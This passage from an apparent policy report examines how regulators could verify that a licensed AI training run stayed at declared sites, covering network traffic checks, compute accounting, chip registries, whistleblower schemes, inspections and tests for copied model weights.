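| Full updates every 500 steps | 810 GB | 83 minutes | 1.3 gigabits a second |
| 4-bit updates every 500 steps | 203 GB | 83 minutes | 0.3 gigabits a second |
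| Covenant-style updates every 30 steps | 11 GB | 5 minutes | 0.3 gigabits a second |
| Covenant-style updates every 500 steps | 11 GB | 83 minutes | 0.02 gigabits a second |

None of these runs has shown that the last combination works for a large model, but an inspector should allow for it.

If an inspector finds 650 gigabits a second flowing in both directions throughout a run, another site is almost certainly taking part. But the inspector can't conclude from low traffic that the run stayed in one place, because an honest developer can easily send more traffic than DiLoCo does. If Meta had copied a 5 TB checkpoint to another building every 1,000 steps as a backup, it would have sent about 7 gigabits a second, five times as much as DiLoCo sends with full updates.

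The direction of the traffic is more informative. Backups go out, whereas updates from other sites have to come in, and a pre-training run needs little data from outside. Streaming the developer's 62 TB of training data into the site over the 67 days would average less than 0.1 gigabits a second. The address at the other end may not help identify another site, because Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through an ordinary commercial storage service.

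A developer that wants to bring in an old model needs even less bandwidth. The model's 810 GB can cross a 1-gigabit-per-second link in under two hours, and the link can then go unused for the rest of the run. Averaged over 67 days, the transfer uses about 1 megabit per second.

The inspector has four main ways to deal with this, from weakest to strongest: counting the traffic, capping it, fingerprinting its content, and disconnecting the site.

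### Counting the traffic

Network cards and switches already count the bytes that pass through them. A small program can collect the counts and raise an alarm when they exceed a threshold. This costs little and reveals almost nothing about the developer's work.

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, 2026) tested whether traffic between servers could show that a company was training models and not just running them for customers. They used two servers, each with two A100 chips (the generation before the H100), connected by a 100-gigabit link. A monitoring program on each server reported the byte counts every 15 seconds.

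To test ordinary training, the researchers further trained two existing language models, a dense model with 8 billion weights and a mixture of experts. For comparison, they had other models answer questions and generate images and videos. They then repeated the dense model's training using DiLoCo, with 500 steps between exchanges.

| Activity | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB a second |
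| DiLoCo | Mostly none, with bursts of 0.15–0.20 GB a second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kB a second |
| Answering questions in text | About 10 kB a second |

DiLoCo reduced the total data transferred from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts were still at least 150 times the alarm threshold of 1 MB a second, so the monitor detected it. Image generation came fairly close to the threshold. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded it, so a real system would need an exception for loading.

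The developer in this design runs the monitoring program on its own machines and can falsify its reports, which is why Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable". The monitor also covered only the main network link and the connections inside each server, so it would not have detected traffic on a separate management network. It took a reading only every 15 seconds, so a developer could try to send short bursts of data between readings, although a second alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour would limit this.

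They also tested only the basic form of DiLoCo. With Covenant's compression, an update for the 8-billion-weight model would take about 220 MB. The developer could send that over four minutes at less than 1 MB a second, and repeat this about nine times an hour without setting off the second alarm. Nobody has tried this against the monitor, but the arithmetic suggests that the threshold would not catch it.

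The bigger problem for a one-site licence is that the experiment measured links inside a cluster. Those links are always busy during a licensed training run, so the inspector would need to put the counters at the site's outer boundary, where legitimate traffic is much heavier than 10 kB a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a chip serving customers handles up to about 10,000 tokens a second, at two bytes each. A campus with 16,384 such chips alongside the training cluster could exchange up to 2.6 gigabits a second with its customers, twice as much as DiLoCo with full updates. Counters are therefore most useful at a site that only does training. The inspector should take the readings from boundary equipment that the developer can't reprogram.

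### Capping the traffic

A cap stops excess traffic instead of reporting it afterwards. The inspector installs a device at each gateway that slows everything down to an agreed rate. With a cap of 1 MB a second, an update for the Llama model would take this long to arrive:

| Form of the update | Size | Time to arrive | Training steps in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 810 GB | 9.4 days | 81,000 |
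| 4 bits per weight | 203 GB | 2.3 days | 20,000 |
| Covenant-style | 11 GB | 3.1 hours | 1,100 |

The first two would be almost useless because the copies would drift too far apart between exchanges. The third is more worrying because an exchange every 1,100 steps is only about twice the interval at which DiLoCo works well. The cap would make sharing inefficient but might not prevent it. A cap of 0.1 MB a second would stretch the interval to 11,000 steps, which seems much safer.

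Caps this low also block legitimate transfers. At 1 MB a second, the 62 TB of training data would take almost two years to arrive, so the developer would have to load it before the cap came into force. Backups would have to stay on site. A campus that also serves customers would need a separate network for them, as the licence already requires for the machines that hold trained weights.

Allowing fast links and cutting them off at random times would be less disruptive, but it probably wouldn't work. In Reddy's simulation of the 22,000-weight network, missing 2% of exchanges made no clear difference, and missing 10% raised the final loss by about 2–4%. The loss rose by 16% only when sites missed about a quarter of the exchanges in long outages. Decoupled DiLoCo is designed to tolerate interruptions.

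### Fingerprinting the content

A network tap lets the inspector check what the data is as well as how much there is. The tap copies the traffic on a cable, splits it into blocks and hashes each block. In the system that Cankaya proposes for treaties, the inspector receives only the signed hashes, and the developer has to store the original data. Later, the inspector picks some blocks at random. The developer must produce the matching data in a closed room, where a program checks what the data was for and reports only the agreed result.

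Checking chosen blocks of incoming data works well at the boundary of a pre-training site because the developer has already committed to its training data. Every incoming block should belong to the committed dataset or to a short list of other permitted items, such as software updates. A training update from another site would be neither. If the developer encrypts its traffic, it has to decrypt the chosen blocks and show that encrypting them again produces the same encrypted data.

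Random checks also suit this kind of cheating, because sharing has to continue throughout the run. With an exchange every 500 steps, a million steps need 2,000 exchanges. Even if each update takes only 11 GB, that adds 22 TB to the 62 TB of honest data, so about 26% of the incoming traffic is illegitimate. The chance that 20 random blocks include at least one from an update is

P = 1 − 0.74^20 ≈ 99.8%

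A single delivery of an old model is harder to catch this way. An 810 GB model sent along with the 62 TB of data makes up 1.3% of the total, so checking 20 random blocks has only a 23% chance of finding any of it. But checking blocks takes little compute compared with repeating training, and checking 350 raises the chance to 99%. The inspector could even compare every incoming hash with the committed dataset, if the developer sends the data in the same blocks that it hashed before the run.

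Both sides have to trust the taps. Cankaya suggests building them from very simple devices that nobody can reprogram, buying the parts from different suppliers, and having several devices calculate the same hashes so that a faulty or rigged one stands out. The developer also gets a copy of everything the tap sends to the inspector, so it would notice if the tap leaked the developer's secrets. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, two teams, Ulyssean and Amodo Design, have built prototype taps. The complete system is still a proposal. Cankaya presents it as a working draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes.

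A tap can check only the cables it sits on, and it helps less with traffic that nobody can list in advance. If customers send images to a model at the same site, someone could hide an update inside files that look like ordinary images. This is another reason to keep customer traffic away from the training network.

### Disconnecting the site

For pre-training, the inspector can avoid most of these problems by having the developer load the data and then unplug the cables. Loading 62 TB takes about 14 hours at 10 gigabits a second, or the developer could bring the data in on a few dozen drives. The inspector checks the data against the commitment, confirms that nobody has loaded an old model along with it, and seals the connections.

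Pre-training works well in a disconnected data centre because the developer chooses all the text in advance and the model learns from it without contacting anything else. The developer can load spare data in case it wants to change the mixture during the run. The finished model is the only large file that has to leave the data centre. The hashes of 1,000 checkpoints fill 32 kB, which an inspector could take out on paper if necessary.

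The main drawback is inconvenience. The Llama run failed about once every three hours, so engineers and spare parts would have to be on site. Engineers elsewhere could follow the run over a one-way link, with a transmitter inside the data centre and only a receiver outside, which lets progress reports out and nothing in. The inspector should keep this link slow, because a fast one could be used to send updates to an undeclared model in another building.

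If the engineers outside also need to send commands, a channel of 10 kB a second would be plenty for typing. Over 67 days it could bring in at most 58 GB, which would help a developer very little because it is less than a tenth of the Llama weights at 16 bits, or about five Covenant-style updates.

Someone could still carry drives in by hand. With one delivery a day, exchanges would happen about every 15,000 steps, which is too rare for DiLoCo to work well. The greater danger is a single drive with an old model on it. Inspectors therefore have to search people and equipment at the door, and the tests for a sudden swap in the training record are still necessary.

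### Why reinforcement learning is different

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, many of which need tools such as a web browser, a search engine or a program that runs code. If the tools are outside the site, the model can't train without a connection to them, and the developer can't commit in advance to the web pages the model will open.

Help from other sites is also much harder to notice in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because those sites can generate the attempts and send them in as text, and the declared site only has to update the weights. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* notes that this work is easier to spread out than pre-training. In INTELLECT-2, a public run of this kind, more than 800 machines took part, and those generating attempts used four times as much compute as those training the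 model. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each fill only 40 GB at four bytes per token, but a model the size of Llama would need about 8 × 10^21 FLOP to generate them.

The outgoing traffic is more revealing, because the other sites need fairly recent weights. According to Epoch AI, they can often use a version two to five steps old. If the declared site sent out all 810 GB every few steps, even a simple counter would show it. Compression would shrink the weights, but the developer would still have to send new ones regularly.

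A developer can do some reinforcement learning without an outside connection by hosting the tools in the data centre. Programs that run code or check mathematical answers can run on local machines, and a stored collection of web pages can stand in for part of the internet. The inspector would have to approve any trained model used as a judge, because it could pass on what it has learned. For tasks that need live tools, the best option is probably a single gateway that allows only listed services, with a network tap and a complete log of requests and answers. This is weaker than disconnection, so it seems sensible to disconnect the site during pre-training and open the gateway only for reinforcement learning.

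### Cables and hidden channels

All four methods assume that inspectors know about every connection. Before the run, they have to compare the developer's map with the actual building. They follow each cable from the training machines to its other end, and open the ducts where cables enter the building to look for any that aren't on the map. The search should include the networks that control power, cooling and door locks, and the separate network that engineers use to restart servers. A fibre that looks internal may lead somewhere else, so technicians can measure its length by sending a pulse of light down it and timing the reflection. Light travels about 200 km through glass in a millisecond. Since the pulse has to travel there and back, a reflection after one millisecond means the fibre is about 100 km long.

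A single inspection isn't enough, because someone could add a cable the next day. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring the outer perimeter, the taps' own cabling, everyone who enters the building, and the devices they touch. Inspectors would also check seals and sensors at random times.

Data can also enter or leave a building without a normal cable, for example by radio or sound. Cankaya would install sensors that detect suspicious signals and send the inspector only an alarm, so that they can't be used to spy on the developer.

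The inspector can ignore very slow hidden channels, because a developer who shares training between data centres has to move at least several gigabytes again and again. A channel that carries 1 kB a second could leak a password almost instantly, but it would take more than four months to deliver one 11 GB update. The inspector can therefore concentrate on hidden fibre and radio equipment. The radio sensors matter because a good mobile connection would be fast enough to carry the updates.

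These checks don't cover a data centre that the inspector doesn't know about and that trains its own model without exchanging anything with the declared site. Finding such data centres is a separate task.

### Allowing several declared sites

If the regulator licenses several sites for one run, the sites have to exchange updates, so the inspector can't disconnect them from each other. But the inspector can require that whatever enters one site has just left another licensed site.

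Suppose four declared sites train the Llama model with DiLoCo. Taps at every gateway hash each incoming and outgoing block, and a program compares the lists of hashes. If a block enters site A and no other declared site sent it, it must have come from somewhere undeclared. If a block leaves site B and never arrives at another declared site, someone else may have received it. The lists are short, at about 26 MB for an 810 GB update divided into 1 MB blocks.

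The taps at both ends have to read the same data. Networks change the address information on data as it travels, so the taps should hash only the contents. Links between data centres usually encrypt the data, so both taps have to sit where the data is encrypted, or both where it is not. Networks resend lost blocks, so the program has to accept duplicates.

The machine that combines the updates must also be at a declared site. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the program that combines them runs on ordinary processors, so a developer could put it in a building without any AI chips, where an inspector might not think to look. The program could then secretly add updates from an undeclared site.

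This step is easy to repeat, because averaging four updates takes only about 1.6 trillion additions, compared with 3.9 × 10^19 operations for a single training step. The inspector can have a trusted machine combine the four hashed updates and compare the result with the weights that the sites received. The two would differ if a fifth site had contributed. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the inspector also needs to know which sites contributed to each exchange and how heavily each one counted. Douillard and colleagues already record this in a log, which lets them replay a run and get exactly the same weights.

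Matching hashes show that an update came from a declared site, but not that the site computed it. An undeclared data centre could send its work to site A over a hidden cable, and site A could pass it on as its own. Each of the four sites therefore needs the same inspection of cables, doors and radio signals as a single site. The developer can make this easier by putting the four on a closed network with no internet connection, so that every cable leaving one site has to end at another.

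## Accounting for computing power inside and outside the site

An inspector who has checked the training record and the cables can also compare the computing used in the declared run with what the site's chips could have done in the time available. The inspector doesn't need to see the weights to do this. A large difference in either direction needs an explanation. But the comparison covers only the declared site, so the inspector also needs ways to find chips that the licence does not name.

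### Comparing the run with the site's capacity

The number of training operations a site can perform is

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that goes into training. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. An H100's peak is 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. At 40% utilisation, roughly what Meta achieved, the Llama cluster performed

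16,384 × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 6.5 × 10^18 operations a second

and needed about 68 days for 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The inspector can count the chips and time the run, so it is easiest to work backwards and see what utilisation the declaration implies:

| Declared tokens | Chips | Days | Implied utilisation | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6 trillion | 16,384 | 68 | 40% | The totals agree |
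| 15.6 trillion | 16,384 | 90 | 30% | Surplus: slow code, breakdowns or hidden work |
| 15.6 trillion | 16,384 | 40 | 68% | Shortfall: possibly help from elsewhere or an older model |
| 15.6 trillion | 4,096 | 68 | 160% | Shortfall: impossible for this site alone |
| 3.9 trillion | 4,096 | 68 | 40% | The totals agree, even if three other sites took part |

A surplus means the chips had more time than the declared run needed. In the 90-day case, a cluster capable of 40% utilisation had 22 days to spare, enough for 1.2 × 10^25 operations on another model. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as a faulty network, or it may have used the chips for other work, in which case it should be able to show the results.

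A shortfall means the site could not have done everything the developer declared, so either other chips did part of the work or the run began from an existing model. The inspector has to use the peak speed for the declared number format, because an H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The implied 68% of peak speed at 16 bits would be 34% at 8 bits, which is ordinary.

This method cannot catch the case in the last row of the table, because the developer declares only the data that its own site processed. Repeating parts of the training, as described earlier, would expose the data processed elsewhere.

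### Estimating utilisation

Utilisation is the hardest number to establish. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put it between below 1% and about 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and code. They say developers commonly reach about 50% in training. They describe three ways to do the accounting, based on chip-hours, energy use and patterns of activity.

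Chip-hours are the simplest to measure, since cloud companies already bill by them. The inspector assumes that the developer ran its code efficiently and calculates how many chip-hours the declared run explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

The inspector uses a high utilisation figure so that a developer can't finish the declared run faster than it admits and use the saved time for something else. But this can make an honest developer look suspicious. The Llama run took about 26.7 million chip-hours. If the inspector assumed 50% utilisation, the declared run would account for only 21.3 million of them, and the rest would be enough for another 9.5 × 10^24 operations.

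Baker and colleagues suggest basing the figure on similar runs, or helping the developer reach it and paying compensation if necessary. An inspector who repeats training segments could also time them on the same type of chip. If the declared program runs much faster in the test than it did in the original run, the developer has to explain the difference. The inspector should also look for deliberately slow code, because it would let a false declaration pass the timing test.

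The energy method starts from the electricity the chips use:

operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

An H100 rated at 700 watts and performing 400 trillion operations a second does about 570 billion operations per joule. That ratio changes with the clock speed, the number format, the cooling and the amount of data the chip moves to and from memory. It also changes with the weather, which made Meta's throughput vary by 1–2% over the course of a day. Baker and colleagues think researchers could model the ratio with small errors for any given workload, but they list this as an unsolved problem.

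Repeated work also uses energy. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per weight per token to the usual six. With this repetition, the Llama run would have needed 5.1 × 10^25 hardware operations, although the standard formula would still give 3.8 × 10^25. Without a limit on repeated work, a developer could pass off 1.3 × 10^25 operations on another model as recalculation.

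The third method compares power use and network traffic over time with the pattern the declared program should produce. A second model would probably disturb that pattern. But Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to finish the declared work in fewer chip-hours while imitating the expected pattern, and nobody has established how feasible this is.

### Meters and logs

A few ordinary electricity meters can measure a whole data centre's power use, but the inspector then has to subtract the power for cooling, processors and network equipment. Meters on each server or rack give a better estimate. Measuring each chip might require changing the server. With any of these methods, the inspector has to seal the meters and search for unmetered cables and backup generators. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the meters on site under the developer's supervision, as nuclear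 inspectors do with their own equipment, so that the meters don't need an outside connection.

Chips can also count their own operations, and the software that assigns work to the cluster records which program ran on which chips. If the inspector could trust these logs, most of the estimation would be unnecessary. But the developer controls the machines that produce them, so they are more useful as a cross-check. To hide three days of other work, the developer would have to alter the logs so that they still agreed with the meters, the times of the checkpoint hashes and the record of breakdowns.

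### What a 5% error can hide

Even an accurate estimate leaves room for a large hidden run. A 5% error in the Llama total is 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is about four times the compute of Covenant-72B, the largest of the public internet runs described earlier, and almost twice the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

The whole cluster could do that much work in 3.4 days. An honest developer could easily lose as much time to breakdowns, which the earlier estimate put at 78 hours. An inspector looking only at totals could not tell whether the chips spent that time restarting or training something else.

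The problem grows with the size of the run. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, 5% is 5 × 10^25, more than the entire Llama run. Compute accounting can therefore limit the amount of hidden training but can't rule it out. Baker and colleagues think such methods suit rules that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing.

They also point out that a developer could combine a small violation at a declared site with another small one elsewhere. They suggest setting a stricter limit for each check, such as half the overall limit. A regulator that wanted to detect 10^25 FLOP of hidden training would then look for 5 × 10^24 FLOP at the declared site and the same amount elsewhere. The amount at the declared site is 13% of the Llama run, which seems a realistic target for good meters and logs.

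### Chip registries

A developer that wants to cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to notice. Careful accounting at the declared site therefore achieves little if nobody looks for other sites.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for tracking chips rather than data centres. Fewer than 20 factories can make the most advanced chips, but the world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which contain no AI chips. At the time, more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to non-AI computing.

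A chip registry lists each AI chip with its identifier, owner and location. Owners have to report sales and moves, and inspectors visit a random sample to confirm that the chips are where the registry lists them. For a one-site licence, the registry is mainly useful because it lists the developer's other chips. If the developer owns 50,000 chips and has declared 16,384, the inspector can ask what the rest were doing during the run.

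Every chip needs an identifier that is hard to copy. The H100 contains a secret digital key that can serve this purpose, although Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note serious doubts about how well such keys resist attack. If inspectors visit in person, a simpler method may be enough. They can coat part of the chip's casing with glue containing glitter, photograph the random pattern that forms as it dries, and compare the pattern with the photograph on the next visit.

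Registries are still a proposal. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought governments could set one up in less than a year, but they knew of no central record of the millions of AI chips already in use. New chips are much easier to include because factories can register them before sale. For old chips, a government would have to rely on owners' reports, sales records and searches, so a registry would have gaps for years.

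### Locating chips by signal delay

A registry is more useful if inspectors can check locations without visiting. As in Aguirre's proposal, a server times how quickly a chip returns a message signed with its secret key. The round-trip time t sets an upper limit on the distance d:

d ≤ c × t ÷ 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. The chip is usually much closer than this limit, because light is slower in fibre and network equipment adds delays. With servers in several cities, each server's limit gives a circle around it, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

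A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. If someone moved a chip from Frankfurt to a site 10,000 km away, a server in Frankfurt would have to wait at least 67 milliseconds for a reply. However, an attacker who extracted the chip's secret key could reply from any computer near the server while the chip was somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states.

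Disconnecting the declared site from the internet is one of the best protections there, but a chip may need a connection to answer, so measuring signal delay doesn't suit a disconnected site. Inspectors can count the chips at that site by hand and use signal delay for chips elsewhere. If many of those remote chips stop answering at once, inspectors have a reason to investigate.

Harack and colleagues raise the political objection that revealing precise chip locations could endanger military sites. They suggest using less precise measurements. Alternatively, a state could take public responsibility for its military chips and answer questions about them without revealing where they are.

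In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that signal-delay checks were two to four years away and might not require new hardware. Rahman was less optimistic in May 2026, writing that current hardware lacked the mechanism and that owners could add it only to chips with suitable firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip). A separate security processor in a sealed case around the chip might be quicker. Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips.

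### Satellites and power data

Satellite images already work well for detecting very large sites, which need substations, cooling equipment and years of construction. Rahman considers frontier data centres too large to hide. Infrared images can reveal waste heat, and electricity grid records can show where demand is growing.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes. One quarter of the Llama cluster would need a similar amount. Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a site of this size would not stand out. It is also hard to tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one in satellite images. The best clue may be the cooling equipment, which a developer could probably disguise.

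The task gets harder as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite growth in computing per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, work that needs 6 megawatts now would need only 2.3 megawatts in two years. They think searching for buildings might work if the regulator worried only about sites with more than 50,000 chips.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement for the same reasons. A developer could hide a site from satellites by building underground or underwater, but would then need specialised contractors, which tends to increase the number of people who know about the site.

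### Whistleblowers and interviews

Large AI projects involve many people. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, 222 of them as core contributors, and such lists usually leave out the people who build and maintain data centres. If a second site secretly took part in a licensed run, its technicians might notice that the chips were busy, and engineers would have to make the two sites work together.

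Whistleblower programmes exist in other industries. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that follow from their reports, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Congress has considered a similar scheme for reporting illegal exports of AI chips, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Rahman says the Senate has passed. A new programme for reporting undeclared training could be set up with existing technology.

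Baker and colleagues describe how an inspector could protect informants. Relevant employees would regularly visit an office that the inspector controls, and every visit would last the same length of time, so that a long conversation would not give anyone away. The inspector could also show employees the parts of the developer's declaration that concern their work. An employee who knew of no violation might still notice that the declaration listed the wrong number of chips.

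Interviews can work even when nobody wants to report anything, because people trying to tell the same false story may contradict one another. Their main weakness is that a developer can limit the secret to a few loyal employees. Baker and colleagues add that this will become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering, although people will probably still build and maintain the data centres.

### Challenge inspections

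A tip, an unusual power bill or missing chips give the inspector a reason to visit a site that the licence doesn't mention. A challenge inspection takes place at short notice, so the developer has little time to remove evidence. The United States and Russia carried out 18 such inspections a year at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022, according to Rahman. Challenge inspections for AI chips have only been proposed so far.

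Inspections seem particularly useful against training split across several sites, because evidence at one site can lead inspectors to the others. Rahman recommends visiting all the suspected sites at the same time, since any left unvisited could continue the run. The law would have to define when an inspector can demand entry. Harack and colleagues warn that, under a treaty, a state might request access for reasons unrelated to AI.

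### How many chips to inspect

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine to catch a hidden run without tip-offs. The calculation assumes that the chips' firmware hashes the weights in memory at random moments. The inspector confirms each chip's serial number, reads the recorded hashes and looks for signs of tampering.

The number of chips to inspect in each period is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)] × Tₘ ÷ T

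where q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Shavit's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each period | About 19,000 |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 90% |
| H | Size of the run in FLOP | About 10^25 |
| a | Operations one chip can do in a day | 2.6 × 10^20 |
| C | Number of chips in the world | 10 million |
| f | Recorded hashes per chip per day | 0.1 |
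| Tₘ | Length of an inspection period in days | 30 |
| T | Length of the run in days | Makes little difference |

The run needs at least H ÷ (a × T) chips, and dividing that number by C gives the share of all chips that took part. The term 1 − e^(−f × Tₘ) is the chance that a participating chip recorded at least one hash during the period, which is 95% here. Their product, q, is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run. The chance that s chips all miss it is (1 − q)^s, and the formula sets s so that this chance is small enough. The factor Tₘ ÷ T reduces the number of inspections for a long run, because inspectors get several chances to catch it.

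The result is about 232,000 inspections a year. Shavit assumes one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, especially if the owners send the chips to a central place, so the world would need about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The calculation guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, because hashes from the first H operations don't prove that the developer went over the limit. The firmware is also still hypothetical. Harack and colleagues leave this kind of recording out of their main proposals because they consider it speculative.

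With Shavit's other settings, the formula puts the number of inspections a year at about 2.4 times the number of runs of size H that all the world's chips could complete in a year at full speed. If the total computing power of those chips doubles, the number of inspectors has to double too.

Shavit's estimate already allows for considerable growth. His 10 million chips were more than five times the world's stock in 2022, and he assumed that each would be three times as fast as an H100. That makes 30 million H100-equivalents. Since then, production has risen quickly. According to estimates that Baker and colleagues cite, NVIDIA shipped about half a million H100s in 2023 and was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. Once the world passes 30 million H100-equivalents, 232 inspectors are too few:

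| World stock in H100-equivalents | Inspectors for runs of 10^25 FLOP | Inspectors for runs of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 232 | 23 |
| 100 million | 770 | 77 |
| 300 million | 2,300 | 232 |

A regulator that raises its threshold as fast as the stock grows can keep the same number of inspectors. But if better training methods produce the same abilities with less computing, the regulator may want to lower the threshold instead. It would then need more inspectors, both because the stock has grown and because the threshold is lower.

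Checking a single company is much easier. For a developer with 100,000 H100s, Shavit's table gives 771 inspections a year for runs of about 10^25 FLOP, few enough for one person to handle. This assumes that the regulator knows about all 100,000 chips, so the method still depends on a registry.

### Work divided among cloud accounts

A developer can also rent chips from several cloud companies or through several accounts. A registry would list those chips under the cloud companies' names. Seferis and Fist propose that the cloud companies look for divided runs in information they mostly collect already.

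The method assumes that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, and that these companies verify their customers' identities and share reports on large jobs with one another or a regulator. It also assumes that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. The companies would not need to see the customer's code or data.

The provider first classifies each job by comparing it with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as potential training. If the legal limit is 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold for total operations at 10^24, so that the system also detects the parts of a larger run.

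The second step adds up the computation used by each customer's jobs. It combines successive jobs, and it combines simultaneous jobs if they exchange more than a set amount of data. If the total or the combined speed is too high, the system flags the customer for inspection. In the earlier example of four successive runs, the system would flag the developer at the second run, when the total reaches 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 limit.

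Seferis and Fist also consider a developer that disguises training as something else. They argue that the developer can add misleading activity but can't remove the operations and data transfers that training needs, so the job will still exceed the thresholds.

They support all this by reasoning through scenarios. They ran no experiments and report no error rates, so nobody knows what share of divided runs the system would catch or how many lawful customers it would flag. They note that researchers have tested similar methods on public records of cloud jobs, but that those records don't resemble frontier training.

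False alarms could be common. Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold so low that a developer staying below it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, the threshold equals the full speed of about 1,070 H100s. For 10^25 FLOP, it equals only 107 H100s, which many ordinary customers might rent. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections to miss fewer runs, but they expect only a few customers to be large enough to matter.

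The method could also miss some divided runs. Adding up successive jobs works only if the identity checks reveal that different accounts belong to the same developer. For simultaneous jobs, the system relies on the amount of data they exchange, and Seferis and Fist concede that it fails if the sites need to exchange almost nothing. They would set the threshold by multiplying the size of the model by the number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude. For the Llama run, dividing by 1,000 gives 810 TB. The compressed updates described in the previous section would total only about 22 TB, so the threshold would have to be much lower to detect them.

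A developer that trains in its own data centres does not appear in these records, so the regulator would have to require the same reports from those data centres.

### Which countermeasures to use

Rahman rated six possible responses to training on undeclared sites. The ratings are judgements and not measurements:

| Countermeasure | Effect on private developers | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
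|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration rules that also count chip memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

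Rahman's modelling suggests that large training runs can be split across small unregistered sites at extra cost. The recommended measures therefore focus on chips and people, because a developer needs more of both when it divides a run. The rejected bandwidth caps would apply to internet connections in general, but a cap at the gateway of one declared site, where the inspector controls the equipment, affects nobody else and can still be worthwhile.

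Whistleblower rewards are the obvious first step for a national licence, because a government can introduce them without waiting for new hardware. It could then set up a registry of new chips, with challenge inspections to investigate discrepancies, and add signal-delay checks as suitable chips replace older ones.

A treaty between rival states would need further checks, because a state can keep its employees from talking to foreign inspectors and may be able to extract the keys from its chips. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but could probably do so after about five years of serious work.

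## Testing the finished model for help from earlier models

After the run, the inspector can examine the model itself. The developer may have copied some of an older model's weights, which breaks the fresh-start condition. Copying leaves a strong statistical trace that researchers have become good at finding. The developer may instead have trained fresh weights on text that an older model wrote, which is called distillation. Distillation does not break the condition and leaves no such trace in the weights, so the main question is how much of the earlier computing a regulator should count.

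### How to recognise copied weights

A layer's hidden units can be in any order without changing what the network does, and training from random weights is equally likely to end at any of these orders. Unit 17 in one model is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 17 than any other unit in the same layer of a model with a different seed, even if both learned from the same text. But if a developer continues training an old model, unit 17 starts as a copy of the old unit 17 and usually stays closer to it than to any other unit in the old model.

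Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a test of whether two models started from independent random weights:

1. For one layer, take the list of weights leading into each hidden unit, in both models.
2. Measure how similar each unit in one model is to each unit in the other.
3. Pair the units off so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
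4. Measure how well the pairing preserves the original order.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of dᵢ²) ÷ [h × (h² − 1)]

Here h is the number of units, and dᵢ is the difference between unit i's position and its partner's position. Suppose a layer has four units. If each is paired with the unit of the same number, every dᵢ is zero and r is 1. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 are paired with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 10 and r is 0.

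With only four units, a perfect match happens by chance once in 24 tries. A Llama layer has 53,248 units, so even a correlation of 0.02 would have a probability of only about two in a million if the models were unrelated. The test then combines the p-values of all the layers:

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L)

For unrelated models with 126 layers, X should be about 252. If every layer gave a p-value of 0.01, X would be about 1,160, far higher than chance could plausibly produce.

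### Error rates

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. It detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. They also trained two 7-billion-weight models on the same data with different seeds and data orders. The main tests gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.82 at four points in training, so the shared data did not cause a false alarm.

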